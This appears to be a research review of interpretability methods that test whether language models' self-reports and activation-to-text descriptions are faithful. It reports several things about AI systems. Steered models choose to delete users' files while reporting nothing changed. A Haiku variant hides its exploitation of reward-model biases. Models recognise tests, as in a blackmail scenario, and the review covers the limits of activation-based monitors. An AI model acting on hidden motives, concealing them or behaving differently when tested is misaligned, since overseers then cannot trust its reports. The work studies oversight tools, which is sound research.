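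The option "pain" may have been a poor label for what the models had received. When Ferrara gave Llama prompts ending in "I feel:" under the pain direction, its completions often described being guilty, ashamed or worthless, and never used a word for physical pain. A model in that state might reasonably not choose "pain", but this can't explain why the larger Qwen model, without the extra fine-tuning, reported no change all 17,640 times.

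In these trials, the injection wasn't applied to the report's tokens. When Ferrara applied it throughout, at about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used, models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage someone else had written. The injection affected the model's writing about emotion in general, including its reports about itself.

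Sadness and fear had more effect on the reports. With the injection kept on, models named the injected emotion more often when reporting on themselves than when judging the neutral passage in 6 of 20 comparisons, and less often in 2. The clearest case was the smaller Qwen model, which named fear in 37.2% of reports about itself and 7.5% of judgements of the passage. Ferrara made many comparisons, so a few of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but one this large probably isn't.

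These results seem to conflict with Martorell and Bianchi's finding that steering moves ratings. Part of the difference is that their averaged ratings register small shifts in probability, while Ferrara mainly counted which answer the model chose, and "nothing" was an option. Ferrara also examined the probabilities of eleven possible answers. In the smaller Qwen model, injecting joy, calm, the ocean or music at the highest strength raised the probability of the matching label more than that of any other label. Injecting pain or sadness didn't do this at any strength, so the difference in sensitivity doesn't fully explain the conflict.

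Ferrara also combined the reports with the button task. When the alternative was turning on a lamp, the larger Qwen model without the extra fine-tuning deleted the user's photos in 80% of trials under the pain direction and 29% under the sadness direction. Each button order appeared in half the trials, so always choosing the first button would delete the photos only 50% of the time.

To collect the reports, Ferrara used buttons described as relieving pain but harming the user. Button order mattered much more in these trials. Under the pain direction, the model chose to delete the user's files in 67% of trials when that button came first and 9% when it came second. When Ferrara then asked what had changed, the model named pain in none of its 1,212 reports, including the 373 that followed a harmful choice.

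After a harmful choice, the smaller Qwen model named pain in 5.8% of its reports with the injection and in 15.2% of its reports from the same text without it. The button descriptions mentioned pain, and the model was probably repeating them. An experimenter who saw only the reports with the injection could have mistaken some of them for descriptions of the injected state.

The same direction can therefore change a model's choices and be easy for a probe to recognise while the model reports that nothing has changed, so a report of "nothing" is not good evidence that this state is absent. But the result doesn't establish what a correct report would have been, because it is unclear whose pain the direction represents. Tagliabue and colleagues found that it responded to harm aimed at the model but not to the user's suffering. Ferrara quoted identical insults aimed at the model, a coworker or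 the user, and those aimed at the model produced the strongest response in only some early and middle layers.

### Descriptions that fit any assistant

After the injections, the models seemed to answer questions about themselves differently from questions about someone else. Ferrara gave an uninjected model the answers written under the pain direction at the higher strength, presenting them as another writer's work. The model judged the emotion to be pain in 15% to 79% of cases. When asked about its own state after reading such text, it named pain in only 5 of 1,800 cases.

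Blandfort and Pawar found a related pattern when they asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject. Predictions improved when the models saw the test questions, but they then correlated about as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with the model's own (0.27). Frontier models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge.

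Models made more flattering predictions when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Given only a description, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves on tests where a high rate is harmful, and higher scores on a test of ability.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a tendency across many situations isn't represented in the activations of any single run, so these predictions may not be based on any internal representation of the tendency. A rating of current happiness could in principle be based on a state that is represented in the activations. But a mildly positive rating in a welfare interview may also be the rating a model would give any AI assistant, adjusted to be more flattering. An interviewer could check by asking the model to rate a typical assistant in the same conversation, and by giving the same interview to other models.

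## Can training make a description refer to the right content?

Models that fail to report an internal state can often learn to report it, as Ferrara's positive controls showed. But training on one kind of report may not improve others. The bias vector that made Gemma better at detecting injections also made it mention hints less often. In both cases, the experimenters knew the right answer because they had put the state there themselves. When a state arises naturally, nobody knows the right answer to train on, so researchers have to reward something else they can measure.

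### Rewarding a round trip

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of models to describe activations in words, without using labels. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation where a word would normally go and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and turns them back into a vector. The closer this vector is to the original activation, the larger the verbalizer's reward. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural language autoencoders*, calls this process a round trip.

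The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

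This reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the variance explained kept rising. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. During later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to this starting point. The verbalizer therefore learns its readable English from Claude's guesses, and the reconstruction reward then changes what it writes.

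The reconstructor relies mostly on what the descriptions mean, and they don't seem to contain a private code. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly. This doesn't show that the descriptions are true, however. When another model checked the Opus 4.6 descriptions against the passages Opus had been reading, it found many false claims. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention.

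*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that this autoencoder's claims about a passage's theme were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about particular people or things and 24% for finer details. Most of the false claims were still related to the passage. The descriptions therefore depend on the content, but less precisely than their wording suggests.

With more training, the variance explained rose, but the share of false claims stayed roughly flat. The descriptions did become more informative on five tests where the experimenters knew what an activation should contain, though one of these improved only from 83% to 86%.

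### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

An experimenter can test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then used "rabbit" as its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation at the line break. With strong enough steering, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and about half the time it used "mouse" or "house" instead.

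This resembles the swap of Texas for California in the Dallas experiment, but is a less direct test of the description. The added vector contains whatever the reconstructor associates with mice, so it might have produced "mouse" even if the original activation had nothing to do with rabbits. It might also have worked just by making that word more likely. A stricter test replaces the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited description. This changed the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning, but not in Opus 4.6.

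A second edit makes word promotion a less likely explanation. Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, but a line in the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number. The experimenters then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of that line and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. Making the word "penalty" more likely wouldn't directly produce an odd number. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear in the public version of Opus 4.6.

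Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the model responded to the added vector much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the experiment shows that the altered state affects the choice of number, but that state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

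### Picking out a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that the reconstruction reward measures only whether a description picks out the right activation. They imagine a description that first says a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then says the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would change the reward only if the new wording changed the reconstructed vector. They compare this to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to find him but is wrong about what he did.

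Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, though the results for individual passages were noisy. This seems to count against the objection, but deleting false claims related to the passage also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that this pattern is expected if the reward depends on how close the wording comes to the right region of activation space, since true claims usually come closest. The experiment also tested only claims about the passage, not claims about what the model was doing with it, which are the kind Šekrst and Geld doubt.

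A defender of the method could reply that the verbalizer has to describe a great many activations in limited space, so it has no room for claims that carry no information. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this with Qwen2.5-7B by adding a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to all of Claude's summaries. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence every time, but reconstruction training then removed it from every description within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. The reward therefore discourages text that is the same for every activation.

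Reconstruction training does much less to discourage false text that varies with the activation. The same experimenters trained another verbalizer on summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. They measured the variance explained and the share of true claims before and after reconstruction.

| Claude's summaries | Variance explained, before | Variance explained, after | True claims, before | True claims, after |
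|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second verbalizer received nearly the full reward with descriptions that were more than 99% false. Reconstruction training also made the first verbalizer less accurate.

This is probably partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. A verbalizer trained on only the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67, so identifying what the model has just read seems to be enough to get most of the reward. The false statements may also have carried information. If the same falsehood always goes with the same kind of passage, the reconstructor can learn the association.

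The Qwen verbalizers came from a small model and a small training set, and even the better one was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6. A larger verbalizer might therefore be harder to train to make consistently false claims. But the result shows that a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a description is true, even for claims anyone could check against the passage.

The verbalizer can also supply content that the activation lacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained partly on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. The model had learned to exploit these biases and to hide this. Descriptions of its activations sometimes named the Oxford study, and helped an automated investigator find the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data.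 But the verbalizer began as a copy of this model, so it had learned about the study too. Giving the verbalizer activations from an ordinary version of Haiku would help show whether the name came from the activations or from the verbalizer itself.

None of this matters much if investigators use the descriptions only to decide what to check next, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Šekrst and Geld accept this use of the descriptions. They are concerned about hidden aims and deliberate deception, where investigators studying a production model have no known truth to check a description against. They propose listing claims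 about what a state does separately from the details that identify it, and testing a sample of the claims about what it does by steering.

### Being tested, or reading something artificial

The dispute is clearest for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers care about it because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was going to replace it and that he was having an affair. It didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of one of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

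To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions from 50 random positions in each response and had another model check whether each mentioned being tested. They counted a response as aware if any of its 50 descriptions did. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model itself never mentioned being tested.

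The measure also changed as expected when the experimenters intervened. On all six evaluations tested, steering towards evaluation awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it. The experimenters also had Claude rewrite test questions to sound more natural, such as turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a chatty message from someone in a laboratory. On all eleven evaluations, the rewritten questions produced fewer aware responses than the originals or the same number, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

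Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would have changed in the same ways. Some of the descriptions counted as showing awareness fit their reading. One contains the phrase "consistent with swebench task format" and another "GPQA-style question", which both refer to well-known tests for AI models. A student might paste the same question into a chatbot for help with homework, so recognising the format of a test question isn't the same as believing that it is being used as a test.

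The experimenters built the steering vector from a prompt that told the model it was being tested. The steering result therefore looks like the best evidence for awareness of being tested, but it shows only that the verbalizer mentions testing when that state is present. An exam question could put the model into a different state that the verbalizer describes in the same words.

An experimenter could separate the two readings by comparing two conditions. In the first, a user with a believable reason asks for help with an exam question in its original, artificial wording. In the second, the request sounds natural, but the model can infer from clues that it is being tested. The clues shouldn't mention testing, or the verbalizer could repeat them. The description should appear mainly in the second condition if the state represents being tested, and mainly in the first if it represents artificial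 wording.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer these descriptions to asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested. If asked, the model could use the whole conversation to draw new conclusions, and it might answer dishonestly. The verbalizer receives only one activation, so it has less to draw new conclusions from. Its description is therefore less likely to report a suspicion the model formed afterwards, but "being tested" may still be the wrong name for the state.

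The absence of such a description is also weak evidence. On the blackmail test, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's own writing did. Even when the model wrote that it might be in a test, descriptions from neighbouring words didn't mention testing.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic uses them partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. A vague or partly wrong description can be good enough for a monitor that only selects conversations for a person to read. But Lindsey's team also investigates why models misbehaved, which often requires knowing what drove a model's decision. In those investigations, confusing a model's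 belief that it is being tested with a reaction to artificial wording could lead to the wrong remedy.

### Learning the results of interventions

Training can instead reward a description for matching the result of an experiment. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran interventions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and trained copies of both models to predict the results. In one task, they replaced an activation from a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with one from "Rome is the capital of". The trained model had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. In another, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, and the trained model had to predict the answer without the hint.

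Generic text can't earn this reward, because a prediction has to match what happened in the particular case. To test whether the models had an advantage in predicting their own results, Li and colleagues also trained each model to predict the other's. For the hints, they used the version of Llama trained to follow instructions. The table shows how often a prediction was right about both parts of the question.

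| Task | Model being predicted | Predicts itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied activation | Qwen | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Copied activation | Llama | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removed hint | Qwen | 62.7% | 14.6% |
| Removed hint | Llama | 18.2% | 33.1% |

On the copied activations, both models predicted themselves better than the other model predicted them. But most of this advantage doesn't come from reading the activation. When Li and colleagues left the copied activation out of the question, Qwen's accuracy on itself fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, and Llama's from 48.6% to 45.2%. Each model still predicted itself more accurately than the other model did with the activation. A model may have learned which answers it tends to give to sentences of this kind.

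The hint results are mixed. Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, and training slightly lowered Llama's accuracy on itself, from 21.0% to 18.2%. Li and colleagues point out that each model still predicted itself better than it predicted the other, so neither a generally better predictor nor a generally easier target can explain the whole pattern. But on the simpler question of whether the hint had mattered, Qwen was about as accurate about Llama as Llama was about itself.

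Training did overcome one strong default. Before it, Qwen said that removing the hint would change its answer in only 0.4% of cases.

Li and colleagues also trained models to describe individual features, using existing descriptions as labels instead of intervention results. They scored each new description by how well it predicted where in a text the feature would be active, using a correlation multiplied by 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.1 on its own features that were left out of training. Copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 33.7, so Llama had learned to do more than reuse training descriptions. Llama could also describe whole activations, which it hadn't trained on, scoring 49.7 compared with 21.1 for Qwen.

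A closely related model can share a model's advantage in describing its own activations. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model, described Llama 3.1's activations about as well as Llama 3.1 did (49.3). The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 12.6, but this rose to 33.8 when Li and colleagues first trained a mapping from the smaller model's activations to its own. The ability seems to depend on the describing model having similar activations, even if it isn't the model being described. Someone who only wants accurate descriptions could therefore use a closely related model.

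### Rewarding a mention only when it is deserved

A model might correctly predict that a word would change its answer and still leave the word out of its explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) reports this gap in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Training the models to say whether an inserted word had changed their decision raised the correlation between predicted and actual influence from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still had trouble mentioning the influential words when asked to explain their decisions.

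Cheah and colleagues turned the counterfactual test into a reward. Suppose a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and decides that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The experimenters then insert the word "secretly". The model earns the reward if its explanation mentions "secretly" when the insertion changes its decision, for example to Jordan wanting to take credit, or leaves the word out when the decision stays the same.

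They measured success by the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it, which rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. If half of the insertions change the decision and half of the explanations mention the inserted word, a correlation of 0.664 means the two agree about 83% of the time. The improvement carried over to types of question the models hadn't been trained on, where the correlation was as high as 0.691.

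The training carried over less well to other kinds of influence. Cheah and colleagues trained some models on random words and others on phrases stating what the user believed. Llama showed some transfer from random words to user beliefs but none in the other direction, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Training a model to disclose one kind of influence may therefore not lead it to disclose others.

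A model still gains nothing by mentioning every inserted word, and Cheah and colleagues checked that the models weren't just copying the prompt. But a model could do well without self-knowledge in two other ways. The first is to guess which words would sway anyone, as with "joyous". Having another model guess the influential words from the same prompts would show how well this works. The second is to change its decisions to fit its explanations, which is possible because the same training affects both. A model that learned to be swayed by any striking word, and to mention it, would score well. Its explanations would be faithful, but its decisions would be worse, so the experimenter also needs to check how often irrelevant words change the answer before and after training.

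### Testing explanations on edited prompts

Experimenters choose inserted words and hints in advance, but CHIVE, an automated system for investigating models, looks for causes of behaviour that nobody planted. Its AI agent reads a model's responses to real users' prompts and picks out surprising behaviour. It then keeps editing the prompt until it finds a change that makes the behaviour more or less common.

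In one case, a Gemma model kept misreading the range of a simple function whose parameters were named `max` and `min`. When the agent renamed them `a` and `b`, the error almost disappeared. This is good evidence that the names caused the mistake, and a programmer reading the code would probably not have suspected them. But the agent only removed the meaningful names and didn't swap in others with similar meanings. Also trying `upper` and `lower` would help show whether the error came from what the names mean or from those particular words.

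CHIVE used its investigations to train models in two ways. The first taught them to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both models, Qwen3-8B and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, improved on new investigations and on hints, which the training hadn't included. The training transferred more widely between kinds of influence than Cheah and colleagues found, perhaps because it covered many different causes.

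The gains don't seem to come from self-knowledge. When the developers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well just by reading the transcripts. The developers don't know why Li and colleagues found an advantage with the same pair of models. Llama may have learned the earlier hint task badly. Its guesses about the new answer stayed near chance even after training, so its failure to predict Qwen may be weak evidence about access.

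The second kind of training required the model to say in its own words why it had behaved as it did and to propose edits that would test its answer. This is closer to what people usually want from an explanation, but it worked less well than the first kind. On hints, only the larger model improved noticeably, from a score of 0.59 to 0.68. Because the training target was a written report, a model could match it more closely by learning which causes are common and how such reports usually read, without finding the cause in the particular case.

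The developers also gave these explanations to other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weaker predictors, but the strongest ones did worse with the explanation than with the transcript alone. The developers suggest using such predictions directly as a reward. With a weak predictor, a model would earn reward for pointing out what a stronger predictor could already infer from the transcript, so the choice of predictor would matter a great deal.
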